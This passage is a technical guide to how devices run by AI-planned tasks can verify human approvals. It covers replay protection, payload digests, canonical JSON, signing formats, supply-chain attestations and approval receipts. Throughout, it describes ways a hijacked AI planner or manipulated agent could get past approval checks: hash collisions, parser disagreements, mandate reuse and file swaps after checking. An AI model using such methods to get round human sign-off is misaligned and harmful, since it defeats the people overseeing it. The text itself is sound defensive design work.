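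The controller can solve this by storing the outcome next to the nonce. If the same order arrives again, the controller repeats its first report (5 ml dispensed at 14:02) without running the motor. An identifier used this way is called an *idempotency key*. (An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.) Vuppala's design for access requests, in Biometric Update, also works this way. If the system saves a request but its reply times out, an identical retry from the same authenticated caller gets the original tracking number and creates no second request. He recommends testing this by forcing a timeout at that moment and counting the requests.

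Both of Vuppala's conditions, an identical request and the same caller, also apply to the pump. If a message reuses the nonce but specifies 50 ml, it isn't a retry, and the controller should refuse it. The check on the caller matters when the stored result is confidential, because otherwise anyone with a copy of the order could fetch the result.

If a false report of failure leads the chemist to approve a replacement dose, the nonce list can't catch the repeat because the new approval has a new nonce. An idempotency key can catch it by identifying the piece of work instead of the approval. If she also signs a key such as "experiment 212, step 14", the controller can detect that it has already done step 14 and report the earlier dose. If she wants a second dose, she has to approve it as a new step.

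The controller should keep results and step labels for longer than nonces. It can safely forget a nonce after 70 seconds, because by then the approval has expired. But a dispatcher that was offline for an hour may still need to check whether step 14 happened, and a chemist might approve the step again the next morning.

### Crashes and restarts

The controller has to record the nonce and turn the motor, and it can lose power between the two. If it records the nonce first, a crash can leave the order marked as used with no acid in the flask. If it turns the motor first, a crash can leave acid in the flask with no record, and a retry will add more. Software can't merge the two steps, because writing to memory and moving liquid are separate physical events.

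For acid, the controller should record the dose before dispensing it, since a missing dose is easier to correct than an extra one. The record has to reach permanent storage before the motor starts, because working memory is lost if the power fails. It helps to record "started" before the motor turns and "finished" after it stops. If the controller restarts and finds "started" without "finished", the flask may contain anything from 0 to 5 ml, so the controller should report the outcome as unknown and let someone look at the flask or weigh it.

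Designers can avoid some of this by choosing commands that are safe to repeat. "Close the valve" has the same result however often the controller runs it. "Dispense 5 ml" adds another 5 ml each time. A command to add acid until the flask has gained the weight of 5 ml over its recorded starting weight is almost as safe to repeat as closing the valve, provided that nothing else goes into the flask in the meantime.

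If the nonce list is kept only in memory, as it is in Chio's default store, a restart erases it. The controller will then accept any order that is still valid, including those it ran a minute earlier. The same happens if a technician restores an old backup or installs a new controller under the name "pump 3". If the controller uses a counter instead, restoring an old backup makes it accept numbers it has already seen.

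Permanent storage prevents most of these failures. Without it, the controller can refuse all orders for the first 70 seconds after starting. Every order it ran before the crash expires within W + 2e, so no old order can run again after that wait. Alternatively, it can start work at once but refuse any order whose signing time is earlier than the restart time plus e. Both rules depend on a correct clock, and the clock of a small device without a battery may be days behind when it restarts. Such a device has to get the time from a trusted source before accepting orders.

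Challenges handle lost memory better. If a controller loses its record of the challenges it issued, it rejects the approvals that answer them, so the chemist has to sign again but no task runs twice. This may well justify the extra round trip for a pump that often loses power.

### eBay's study of agent payments

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to let AI agents buy things, even while their users are away. The user approves a *mandate*, an approval artifact containing a signed record of what the agent may buy, and the agent presents it when it pays. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study from eBay, proposed and tested a verifier that checks mandates just before a purchase.

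They consider four threats:

- An attacker, or a scheduler stuck in a retry loop, sends a valid mandate again to the same merchant.
- Someone redirects a mandate to a different merchant or task.
- Details leak from a mandate, and someone uses them to authorise a purchase that the user didn't intend.
- Someone with access to debugging logs copies whole mandates out of them and replays them.

The last threat is easy to overlook. If the laboratory's dispatcher logs complete approvals, anyone who can read the log can send the signed orders in it. Lan and colleagues assume that the cryptography is sound and that nobody has compromised the verifier, and they leave out attacks that flood the network.

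On their reading, AP2 requires a valid signature and an expiry time, but doesn't require the verifier to accept a mandate only once or to check at the moment of purchase that it has the intended merchant. Their verifier adds both checks. It first checks the signature and rejects the mandate if its timestamp is more than Δt old, where Δt is the validity window. It then computes a SHA-256 digest of the context, which includes the task, the agent, the merchant and the permitted action, and compares this with the digest in the signed mandate. Finally it adds the nonce to a store with an atomic check-and-set and sets the entry to expire after Δt. A failure at any step means rejection. (A later section explains why the nonce comes last.)

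Lan and colleagues compared this with a baseline that checked only signature and expiry. The baseline stopped none of the simulated attacks, while the full verifier stopped all of them and wrongly rejected no legitimate requests. They then removed one check at a time:

| Verifier | Repeat in the same context | Replay in another context | Redirected mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Missed | Missed | Missed |
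| With context check | Missed | Stopped | Stopped |
| With nonce check | Stopped | Missed | Missed |
| With both | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

The table is the strongest part of the study because its reasoning holds outside the simulation. A redirected mandate that nobody has used yet would pass a nonce list, and a second copy that matches the context would pass a context check. The 100% success rate is weaker evidence because, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge, it follows from fixed rules and assumes a store whose copies always agree. They didn't report tests with wrong clocks, crashes or a store that lost data.

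In a simulation with a mock merchant, verification took an average of 3.72 milliseconds at 10,000 requests a second. The signature took 2.51 of these, the nonce store 1.01 and the context check 0.20. Any verifier has to check the signature, so the other two checks add about 1.2 milliseconds, which is too short a delay to affect a pump. But at 100 requests a second the three parts took exactly 2.500, 1.000 and 0.200 milliseconds, which look more like settings than measurements, and the total barely changed when the load rose a hundredfold. A real deployment might be slower, especially if the nonce store is on another machine.

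The algorithm also has a gap because it rejects old timestamps but not future ones, and it counts the nonce's lifetime from first use. Suppose Δt is 60 seconds and the signer's clock is an hour fast. The mandate stays acceptable for 61 minutes, but the store deletes its nonce one minute after first use, so an attacker could reuse the mandate about once a minute for an hour. This requires a faulty clock or a dishonest signer, since the attacker can't alter the signed timestamp, but verifiers are partly meant to catch such faults.

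To cope with clock differences, Lan and colleagues suggest a tolerance of 5 seconds either way and say that it wouldn't weaken security. That is true only if the verifier also keeps each nonce for longer. With a validity window of 60 seconds, the tolerance makes a mandate acceptable for 70 seconds, so if the verifier keeps the nonce for only 60, a replay can succeed in the last 10. For a window W and a tolerance e, the verifier should reject timestamps more than e ahead of its clock and keep each nonce for W + 2e.

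Lan and colleagues also underestimate how much memory the nonces need. The number of nonces stored is bounded by the request rate multiplied by the retention time. They concluded that storage depends on peak load and not on the total number of past transactions, because memory use stopped growing at about 12 MB when they tried windows of 5, 30, 60 and 300 seconds at 10,000 requests a second. But each run lasted only 10 seconds, so no run could produce more than 100,000 nonces, whatever the window. At 12 MB, that is about 120 bytes per nonce. In continuous use, a 60-second window would hold 600,000 nonces and need about 72 MB, where they estimate "several megabytes". A 300-second window would need about 360 MB, and a server has room for either.

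Version 0.2 of AP2 addresses repeated use mainly on the buyer's side. A user who is going away can sign an "open" mandate with conditions, such as a price limit, and the agent later "closes" it by signing a specific purchase that meets those conditions. A manipulated agent might close the same open mandate at several merchants. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats every agent as a potential attacker, yet it makes the shopping agent responsible for not signing overlapping purchases. To make this workable, AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests that ordinary code, outside the language model, should check each purchase before it is signed with the agent's key. Payment companies may also reject duplicate purchases but don't have to.

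Nonces and audiences don't solve this problem, because each closed mandate can have a fresh nonce and name the right merchant. Each merchant, like a pump with its own list, has no record of what the others have accepted. A payment company that handles all the purchases could detect the overlap, and so could a shared store that records each open mandate as spent. The laboratory would need such a store if the chemist signed a standing approval for one dose from any pump.

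## How does a node know that the payload is the one that was authorised?

An order with a fresh nonce and the right pump can still ask for 50 ml when the chemist approved 5 ml. To catch the change, pump 3's controller compares the payload's digest with the digest of what she approved. Since anyone can compute a digest, the approved one must be either in the content she signed or on a list the laboratory stored on the controller beforehand.

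Even with a signed digest, one payload can pass for another. The hash function may be weak, or the conversion of the payload into bytes may be ambiguous. The digest may leave out a file that affects the dose, or the controller may run something other than what it hashed.

### Which hash properties matter

An intruder in the dispatcher who holds the chemist's approval for 5 ml must find a second payload, say one for 50 ml, with the same digest. A hash function that makes finding one infeasible has *second-preimage resistance*.

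A hijacked planner has an easier job because it writes the payload itself. It can search for any two payloads with the same digest, one harmless and one harmful. It can then show the chemist the harmless one and send the harmful one to the pump. The only protection is *collision resistance*, which means that finding any such pair is infeasible. A laboratory needs a collision-resistant hash whenever the requester might be hostile.

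NIST rates collision resistance and second-preimage resistance in bits, where n bits means that an attack takes about 2ⁿ operations. SHA-256 has 128 bits of collision resistance. Its second-preimage resistance is 256 − L bits, where L = log₂(message length in bits / 512), so it falls slightly for longer messages. For a one-gigabyte file, about 2³³ bits, L is 24 and the resistance is 232 bits. Neither attack on SHA-256 is feasible. The older SHA-1 has less than 80 bits of collision resistance, and in 2017 researchers from Google and CWI Amsterdam published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest.

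Developers can undo this protection by shortening the digest, perhaps to fit it on a screen. Collision resistance in bits is at most half the digest's length, so an attacker can find a collision in a 64-bit digest with about 2³² attempts, which an ordinary computer can make in minutes.

### Two texts, one order

Most web software exchanges structured data as JSON, a text format of names and values. Here is the acid order in JSON, written by two different programs:

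```
{"action":"dispense","pump":3,"volume_ml":5}
{"volume_ml": 5.0, "pump": 3, "action": "dispense"}
```

Both texts are orders for the same dose, but the first is 44 bytes long and the second 51, and their SHA-256 digests are different. This can happen without an attacker. If the dispatcher stores the order in a database and writes it out again later, the names may come back in a different sequence. If they do, a controller that hashes the new text will refuse an order that the chemist approved.

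The conversion into bytes must always produce the same bytes for equal payloads, or the controller will reject good orders. It must also produce different bytes for different payloads, or an approval for one will also cover the other. The second requirement protects the flask, and a stronger hash can't make up for breaking it, because equal bytes have equal digests under any hash function.

A canonical form is meant to satisfy the first requirement. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (RFC 8785), by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines one for JSON. The scheme removes the spaces between elements and writes numbers and text as JavaScript does, so 5.0 becomes 5 and 1E30 becomes 1e+30. It then sorts the names in every object, including nested objects, and encodes the result in UTF-8, the usual way of storing text as bytes. Lists keep their order, because the order of steps in an experiment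 matters. Both versions of the acid order become the first text, so they get the same digest.

Duplicate names are one trap in JCS. An order might contain `"volume_ml":5` and, later, `"volume_ml":50`. Rundgren and colleagues forbid this, but many JSON parsers (the code that turns text into data) silently keep the last value and drop the other. A canonicaliser that works on the parser's output receives only one volume and can't detect the duplicate, so the parser itself has to reject the order.

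Large whole numbers are a more serious problem because they break the second requirement. JavaScript stores numbers as 64-bit floating-point values, which represent every whole number exactly only up to 2⁵³, or 9007199254740992. The next whole number, 9007199254740993, rounds down to 2⁵³. If the laboratory labels acid bottles with 16-digit numbers, approvals for the bottles with these two numbers have the same canonical form and digest. If the software that selects the bottle reads whole numbers exactly, as Python does, it can use a bottle that the chemist never approved. Rundgren and colleagues tell developers to write such numbers as text, in quotation marks, and to keep integers stored as numbers within ±(2⁵³ − 1).

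Text can cause a milder problem. Some parsers convert dates as they read them, then write "07:45:10Z" back out as "07:45:10.000Z". The time is the same but the digest changes, so the controller refuses the order. As *Determinism* explains, "é" can also be stored as either one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent, and JCS deliberately doesn't convert one to the other. The controller could therefore treat two file names as different even though they look identical on the chemist's screen.

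The sorting is also easy to get wrong. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) uses JCS for signed records of human decisions about halted AI agents, and describes it as sorting names by Unicode code point, the number Unicode gives each character. Rundgren and colleagues instead sort by UTF-16 code units, the 16-bit values in which JavaScript holds text. Plain English names sort the same either way, but a name with an emoji may not. Two programs that sort the names differently would reject each other's signatures.

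### Signing the exact bytes

A signer can avoid canonical forms by signing the exact bytes of the payload, provided everyone passes them on unchanged. JSON Web Signature (JWS), a web standard, and the Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE), a format common in software distribution, both work this way. The sender serialises the payload once and encodes the bytes in base64, which uses a plain alphabet that databases and networks are unlikely to reformat. Spacing and field order no longer matter because nobody serialises the payload again.

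In DSSE, the signature covers a short string that contains the payload and its type. *DSSE Protocol* (2024) defines it as

"DSSEv1" ␣ LEN(type) ␣ type ␣ LEN(body) ␣ body

where ␣ is a space, LEN is a length in bytes and body is the payload. The type tells the receiver how to interpret the payload. It has to be under the signature because the same bytes can mean different things to different programs: a volume of 5 might be millilitres to one pump's software and microlitres to another's. For the same reason the specification advises against a generic type such as "application/json".

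When an order arrives, the controller decodes the bytes, verifies the signature, confirms that it supports the type, and only then parses the payload. With JCS, the controller must parse the whole order before it can verify the signature, so an attacker without a key can feed malformed text to the parser and look for bugs.

Canonicalising keeps signed JSON readable, which makes logging and debugging easier, whereas someone has to decode a base64 payload before reading it. It also suits messages that other machines may legitimately change on the way. The standard for signing HTTP messages, edited by Backman, relies on strict canonicalisation because HTTP allows many transformations in transit.

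At least one security project has moved away from canonicalisation. The old signature format of in-toto, a framework for verifying how software was made, depended on it. Krishna wrote in *in-toto*, the description of a project to replace that format with DSSE, that canonicalisation "should be avoided for security reasons". The laboratory can avoid it too, because its dispatcher has no need to rewrite orders. The chemist can sign the exact bytes, and the dispatcher can log a readable copy beside them, as long as no controller ever acts on the copy.

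### Fields that run together

Some programs join several fields into one string before hashing it. This can violate the second requirement because different field values can produce the same string. If the chemist's software joins the pump number and the volume, 15 ml from pump 3 and 5 ml from pump 31 both become "315". Her approval of the first order is then also valid for the second.

The *TupleHash128* page in the manual for PyCryptodome, a Python cryptography library, describes a bank with this flaw. The bank's program authorises a payment by joining "deposit", the amount and the user name into one string and hashing it, so a payment of 100 to joe is hashed as "deposit100joe". A criminal registers as "000joe" and arranges a payment of 100. The program hashes "deposit100000joe", which is also the string for a payment of 100,000 to joe.

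A separator between the fields helps only if it can never occur inside a field. A comma is safe between two numbers but not between two file names, which can contain commas. Writing each field's length in front of it works for any content, and DSSE does this for the type and the payload. NIST's *SHA-3 Derived Functions* standardises TupleHash, a hash function for lists of strings that encodes the boundaries between them itself. According to the standard, as quoted in *SHA-3 TupleHash in Go* (2024), the lists ("abc", "d") and ("ab", "cd") give different hashes.

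Lengths don't help if the program loses information when it converts characters to bytes. GitHub's *GHSA-jfc7-64v2-mr8c* (2026) reports such a flaw in a JavaScript package from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. When building the DSSE string, the package kept only the low byte of each character, so "t" and "Ŵ" became the same byte. An attacker could replace every letter of the payload's type with a different character with the same low byte, and the signature would still verify. The payload itself was safe, and GitHub rated the flaw moderate. Version 3.2.1 fixed it.

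### When two parsers disagree

A signature over exact bytes proves that the chemist's computer and the controller have the same bytes, but the two machines may still interpret them differently. Suppose a hijacked planner writes an order with two volumes, 5 ml and then 50 ml. The chemist's software keeps the first value and shows her 5 ml. She signs, the bytes reach the controller unchanged, and the signature verifies, but the controller keeps the last value and dispenses 50 ml.

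Canonicalising after parsing would catch this trick. Her software would sign the canonical form with 5, the controller would compute the form with 50, and the signature check would fail. But that protection disappears if the controller parses the order once to check it and again, with different code, to get the volume for the motor. The check could then pass on 5 while the motor receives 50.

*DSSE Protocol* requires the receiver to give the application the same bytes it verified, and forbids parsing the envelope again to extract them. The envelope is JSON and could contain two payloads, so a second parser might pick the unverified one.

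Similar confusion has affected login systems. A vulnerability record at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, describes a flaw in SAMLBase, a library for signed XML login messages. The library may have misused the results of reading and canonicalising the XML, so that an attacker could change the login data without invalidating the signature. In its *2023 security audit report* on in-toto, the security firm X41 found no direct security consequence of ambiguous JSON parsing, but warned that it might cause problems in specific set-ups or once more implementations exist. X41 recommended a strictly defined format for all of in-toto's metadata.

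The laboratory can prevent most disagreements by running the same strict parser on the chemist's computer and the controller. The parser should refuse duplicate names, unknown fields and numbers outside the exact range. The controller should parse each order once and use the result both to check the order and to drive the motor. When an order starts a program, the program's arguments should be passed as a list, not as one line of text. A command shell, the program that interprets typed commands, would split the file name "run 2.json" at the space and pass on two names that nobody approved.

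### What the digest has to cover

A digest that covers only the name of the action protects very little. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) criticise OAuth, the standard people use to let one web service act for them on another, for the same weakness. Its permissions usually cover an operator, such as "transfer", but not the operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". In their simulations, every call with a changed amount or recipient passed a check that covered only the operator.

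The arguments aren't enough either, because other things on the controller can change the dose:

| Part of the payload | Example at pump 3 | Possible result if the digest omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 5 ml | The dose becomes 50 ml |
| Working directory | The folder where the program looks for "calibration.json" | The program loads another pump's file of the same name |
| Environment variables | A setting for the unit of volume | The program reads 5 as centilitres |
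| The program | The dispensing software and its libraries | Altered software ignores the volume |
| Referenced files | The calibration file | The motor takes ten times as many steps per millilitre |

Environment variables are named settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. One of them, PATH, determines which folders the system searches for a program, so changing it can make "dispense" run different software. The controller can start the program with only the variables in the approved payload, so that no other variables affect it.

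The files don't need to travel with the order, since their digests can stand in for them. With H as the hash function and E as an unambiguous encoding, the payload's digest is

D = H(E(arguments, directory, environment, H(program), H(calibration file)))

Changing one byte of the calibration file changes its digest and therefore D. A technician who recalibrates pump 3 invalidates every approval still waiting. The chemist has to sign those orders again, because the same command now turns the motor by a different amount and is no longer the order she approved.

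A digest of a file's contents doesn't cover the file's name or permissions. X41 noted that in-toto didn't verify such metadata, and that this might cause security problems unless the files are inside a container format. If the name or permissions matter to the task, the encoding has to include them.

References in a payload need particular care because what they point to can change. Many laboratories would distribute the dispensing software as a container image, a package with a program and the files and libraries it needs. People usually refer to an image by a tag, such as "dispense:1.4", which is a movable pointer in the registry, the online store that holds the image. *Verified Builds*, a practitioner's guide, warns that an attacker who can write to the registry can move the tag to another image. If the chemist's approval covers the text "dispense:1.4", it remains valid after the move,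 although the program has changed. A web address or an instruction to use the latest version has the same problem. An image digest, written as "dispense@sha256:" followed by 64 hexadecimal digits, matches only one image's content.

A digest can include only values that exist when the chemist signs. She can't sign the volume for "add a tenth of what pump 5 delivers" until pump 5 has finished. For such cases, Sharma and colleagues propose PAuth, in which each server receives the user's task in plain language and works out for itself which call to expect. For "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account", Citi signs the balance it reports, and Chase expects a payment of that balance divided by 4. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi and refuses $101.

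Sharma and colleagues built a benchmark on which PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 adversarial calls. PAuth also spares people from confirming every intermediate value, which they argue would soon become rubber-stamping. However, it depends on a language model at each server to translate the task correctly. They acknowledge that translation errors may occur on more complex tasks, but expect most of them to cause extra requests for approval rather than breaches. For acid, the laboratory could avoid depending on the model by waiting for pump 5's signed report and letting the chemist sign the actual number.

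### Between the check and the motor

Suppose the controller hashes the calibration file, finds the right digest and starts the dispensing program, which opens the file again a fifth of a second later. If another program on the controller replaces the file in between, the dose can be wrong even though the check was correct. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

Checking the file twice leaves less time to swap it, but a swap is still possible. The controller should read the file into memory once, hash that copy and give the same copy to the dispensing program. Swapping the file after that has no effect, provided that no other program can write to that memory. Linux, for example, lets a program create a file in memory and seal it against further changes.

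Keeping the original file open is a weaker defence. If an attacker puts a new file under the same name, the open handle still refers to the original. But if the attacker edits the original in place, the dispensing program reads the edited version. An attacker could also change the program itself after the controller hashes it, so the controller has to run the copy it hashed rather than look up "dispense" by name again.

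Large images don't fit comfortably in memory, and software that runs containers typically checks an image's digest at download, not at each start, so an intruder with administrator rights can alter the unpacked files afterwards. Linux has a feature for this too, called fs-verity, which stores a tree of hashes for a file and checks each block against the tree whenever a program reads it, so the check and the use happen together. It protects the file only if the controller also compares the digest of the whole tree with an approved one. An intruder in the kernel can disable any such mechanism.

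### Software supply chains

Software distributors have long used signed digests for a similar problem, checking that the program someone is about to install is the one its makers built and tested. An attacker who can't alter the source code may still replace the finished program between two steps. DevGuard's *The In-Toto Framework* gives the examples of tampering between build and testing, or while someone uploads an image to a registry. In-toto counters this by having each step sign the digests of what it received and produced. A verifier then checks that the output of one step is the input of the next.

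The signed records are called attestations. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, the middle layer of an attestation names the software it applies to and gives its digest. Another layer contains the claim about that software, such as how it was built, and an envelope carries the signature. In-toto intends attestations for automated policy engines such as Google's Binary Authorization, which can block container images that lack the required ones.

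PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, also publishes attestations. PyPA's *Attestation internals* notes that verifiers may want to apply their own policy to an attestation's contents and signer. That is wise, because a policy that requires only a valid signature accepts anything signed by anyone, as *Verified Builds* points out. Pump 3's controller therefore has to require a signature from a chemist on its list.

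A verifier can detect the wrong payload and still let it through. GitHub's *GHSA-MHG6-2Q2V-9H2C* (2026) describes such a flaw in Sigstore's Ruby software. The verifier compared the software's digest with the one in the attestation and detected any mismatch, but the calling code ignored the result and reported success. It handled the other 11 checks correctly. Until version 0.2.3 fixed the flaw, an attacker with a genuine attestation for one program could use it for any other. Tests with valid files would never have revealed this, so the laboratory should also send its controller a wrong calibration file with an otherwise valid order and confirm that the motor stays still.

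The practice closest to task dispatch is admission by digest. *Verified Builds* recommends verifying software at admission, when a system is about to run it, as well as at build time. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on many machines, an admission controller examines each request to start a container and can refuse an image unless a trusted party has signed its digest. The machine that runs the container then downloads the image by digest and checks the bytes it receives against that digest.

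Only part of this check happens at the executing node. The admission controller is part of the cluster's central control system, which acts as the dispatcher. Normally, the node confirms that it received the image it was told to run, and the central system verifies the signature. An intruder who controls the central system can order a malicious image by its correct digest, and the node will find that the bytes match. An image signature also doesn't cover the volume to be dispensed. The same software runs for 5 ml and 50 ml, so pump 3's controller needs the chemist's signature over the image digest and the arguments together.

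## What must an approval contain before a node can rely on it?

When the chemist signs a payload's digest, she approves one exact order, but the digest doesn't limit how many times the order may run, on which pump or until when. Her approval needs fields for those limits, and they must be inside the signed content because an intruder in the dispatcher can rewrite anything outside it.

### Eight fields and the attacks they stop

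| Field | Value for the acid order | What an attacker can do if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Payload digest | SHA-256 digest of the 5 ml order, its software and its calibration file | Attach the approval to an order for 50 ml |
| Decision | "Approve" | Present a signed refusal as an approval |
| Approver and key | The chemist, key 2 | Use a signature from someone who may approve only water |
| Requester | The AI planner | Use the approval for another program's order |
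| Audience | Pump 3 | Run the order on all 40 pumps |
| Nonce | A random 128-bit number | Run the order twice |
| Validity period | 14:00 to 14:15 | Hold the order until Friday |
| Policy version | Digest of the acid rules, version 12 | Use the approval after someone has relaxed the rules |

The signed content needs a decision field because the chemist can refuse an order as well as approve it. Signing a refusal is meant to stop the dispatcher from passing it off as some other answer. But if her software signs the same content for both answers, the dispatcher can deliver her refusal to the pump as an approval.

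The controller uses the key identifier in the approval to find the key's entry in its own list, and that entry determines what the key's owner may approve. If the controller instead tried every stored key until one matched, it would accept an acid order signed by the colleague who looks after the water.

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) identifies the attack that each missing part of a proof of authorisation makes possible. If the proof leaves out the requester, one agent can use another agent's approval. In the laboratory, a second planner could use the dose that the chemist meant for the first planner's experiment. Naming the requester also lets the controller refuse a task whose requester and approver are the same.

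The policy version matters when the chemist relies on a rule without checking it herself. Suppose version 12 of the acid rules lets acid flow only while the fume hood is running. She approves 5 ml, and a minute later an administrator installs version 13, which drops the hood requirement. If her approval names version 12, it stops working once version 13 is installed. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández identify a policy by a hash of its code and version number, so nobody can edit the rules and keep the old label. However, any edit also voids the approvals still waiting to be used. The laboratory can limit this by hashing the acid rules separately from the water rules.

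### Three designs

Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, proposes a signed record that covers all eight fields. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's standards. The latest version found, number 12, is dated 16 August 2026 and expires in February 2027. HARP, the Human Authorization & Review Protocol, is a draft at version 0.2. Both are labelled "Standards Track", but the label reflects what their authors hope the drafts will become. In August the IETF's website listed Schrock's text as an individual draft without a publication stream, and HARP is also its developers' own proposal.

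*approval* (2026) is a Go package from the agent project Flynn. The project's latest release no longer includes the 7 July version, but that version is a useful contrast because its designers made different choices.

| Field | Schrock | HARP | *approval* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | Digest of the exact action | Digest of the exact action | Name of the action, with an optional target |
| Requester | Named | Not listed | Named |
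| Audience | Required | Not listed | Optional |
| Nonce | Required | Required | Required |
| Expiry | Required | Required | Optional |
| Policy version | Digest of the policy | Not listed | None |

HARP's lack of an audience field may do little harm. The node's own enforcement software creates each request, so a request number that no other node uses can serve the same purpose.

None of the three has had much independent testing. Schrock acknowledges that three of the draft's verification programs come from one repository, and reports that an outside developer's program passed 164 test cases in July. The part a node would check before acting is newer and has one implementation with 27 test cases.

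### Keeping the key away from requester and dispatcher

People usually approve a coding agent's work by clicking a button in the same editor that the agent controls. HARP assumes that an agent or intruder in that environment can tamper with the approval, so it keeps the key on a separate device, such as the chemist's phone, where the planner can't use it. It also treats any relay between the phone and the node as untrusted.

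The dispatcher must not hold the key either. Some approval systems log a person in and then sign on her behalf, which lets an intruder in the system sign anything in her name. Schrock advises verifiers to treat such a signature only as the operator's claim that she approved. The draft recommends keeping keys in protected hardware, but accepts ordinary software where that is impractical.

An attacker who can't access the chemist's key may try to register a new key under her name. The draft therefore requires the organisation, not the operator of the approval service, to control the key that signs the list of approvers. If the operator runs the list anyway, an administrator or several existing approvers must countersign each new entry.

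A message authentication code (MAC) is unsuitable for approvals because any controller that can check the chemist's tag can also forge one. If each pump had its own key, an intruder who took over one pump could forge approvals only for that pump, whose motor they could run anyway. But they could still fabricate evidence that the chemist ordered the dose.

Schrock bans shared keys from every step of verifying a receipt and relies on public-key signatures, which controllers and auditors can check but not forge.

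### Signing an approval with a passkey

A passkey normally logs someone in to a website using the WebAuthn standard. The site sends a random challenge, the person unlocks the key with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the challenge. Schrock uses WebAuthn for approvals by replacing the random challenge with a digest of the whole approval record.

Write D for the payload's digest, H for SHA-256 and E for an unambiguous encoding. The chemist's software first computes the challenge

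C = H(E(D, decision, approver, requester, audience, nonce, validity period, policy version)).

Her browser puts C into a short text, the client data, together with the website's address. The device then signs

A ‖ H(client data),

where A is data from the device itself, including a flag for whether it verified the user by fingerprint or PIN. The passkey never handles the acid order, yet its signature commits to the order through D, C and the hash of the client data.

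The controller recomputes D from the payload it received and C from the approval's fields, then compares C with the challenge in the client data. It also checks the website's address, the user-verification flag and the signature. If it skipped the comparison with C, a signature from one of the chemist's ordinary logins at the same site would pass as an approval for acid.

Many phones copy passkeys to the owner's other devices through a cloud account, so anyone who takes over the account may get the keys. Schrock recommends keys that stay on one device, and wants organisations registering a key to record evidence from the device that the key stays there.

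### Requiring several approvers

A policy can require m valid signatures from a group of n approvers. If each key carries the 1% yearly risk invented earlier, and failures are independent, requiring both of two chemists to sign reduces the risk to 0.01%. But if each chemist is away 10% of the time, the laboratory can't approve anything 19% of the time. Requiring any two of three chemists raises the risk to about 0.03%, but the laboratory is then unable to approve anything only about 3% of the time.

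The signatures must also belong to the same request. Suppose Ana approves an acid order at 9:00 and Ben refuses it. The planner submits the identical order at 9:10, and this time Ben approves and Ana refuses. An intruder in the dispatcher could combine Ana's approval from 9:00 with Ben's from 9:10, although they never both approved the same request.

To prevent this, Schrock adds a random value that every approver of one request signs, alongside a separate nonce for each person. The node, or a component it trusts, has to issue that value. If the dispatcher could choose it, an intruder who controlled the dispatcher could use the same value for both requests.

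*approval* counts several signatures from one key only once, but a chemist with one key on her phone and another on a hardware token could supply two signatures that count separately. The controller's list therefore has to show which keys belong to the same person, so that the node can count people rather than keys.

### One exact task or a grant for many

An approval for one exact task works for dispensing acid, but the planner may propose hundreds of doses an hour. The chemist could instead sign a bounded grant, which allows any task within stated limits, such as at most ten doses from pump 3, each up to 5 ml, until 18:00.

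The main argument for grants is that they reduce consent fatigue. To limit this fatigue, Schrock's draft would reserve individual signatures for rare, dangerous actions and handle the rest with limits and lists of permitted actions. It also suggests watching how quickly people sign and how often they refuse, since someone who signs within a second and never refuses is probably not reading. A grant can also cover a volume that nobody can calculate until the experiment is under way.

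The argument against grants is that the requester chooses what happens within the limits. A hijacked planner could order all ten doses at once, and 50 ml may be dangerous where 5 ml is not. The controller must also compare each order with every limit and keep a running count that survives a restart, whereas with an exact approval it compares digests and records one nonce.

*approval* falls between the two. Each approval works once, for one named action by one agent, but it deliberately doesn't cover the action's arguments, because the surrounding system authorises actions by name. An approval for "dispense" would allow 5 ml or 50 ml. A developer can narrow an approval with an optional signed field called Detail, and putting the payload's digest there would make it exact. Other defaults are permissive too: an approval with no host works on any host, one with no expiry lasts indefinitely, and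 an action missing from the policy needs no approval at all.

Some tokens let their holder narrow a grant before passing it on. Macaroons, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014, do this with a chain of MACs. The service that will later check the token computes a first tag from a secret key K, and each added restriction produces a new tag that uses the previous one as its key:

T₀ = HMAC(K, token identifier)
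T₁ = HMAC(T₀, "pump 3 only")
T₂ = HMAC(T₁, "at most 5 ml")

The planner receives the restrictions and T₂. It can add the restriction "before 15:00" and pass the result to a helper program. Neither the planner nor the helper can remove a restriction, because that would require an earlier tag. The service recomputes the chain from K and checks every restriction.

This is convenient when agents delegate work to other agents, but any machine that can check a macaroon holds K and can create new ones, which is the weakness of every MAC. Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures instead. Both designs limit what a token permits, but its holder can still choose an unsafe action within those limits.

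The laboratory should probably keep exact approvals for acid. A grant makes more sense for rinsing with water, because the worst order its limits allow would only be a nuisance.

### When the approval no longer fits

An approval can have every field and still be wrong when the motor starts. The chemist may have withdrawn it, or someone may have changed what is in the flask. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes a rule called *commit-time authorization*: at the moment an effect becomes permanent, at least one complete and current justification must cover exactly that effect. For the acid order, a justification has five parts:

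- a live grant: the chemist hasn't withdrawn her approval
- current premises: the flask still contains what it did when she approved
- completed dependencies: pump 5 has delivered the water
- a binding: the order about to run is the one she approved
- an eligible path: nobody has cancelled the experiment

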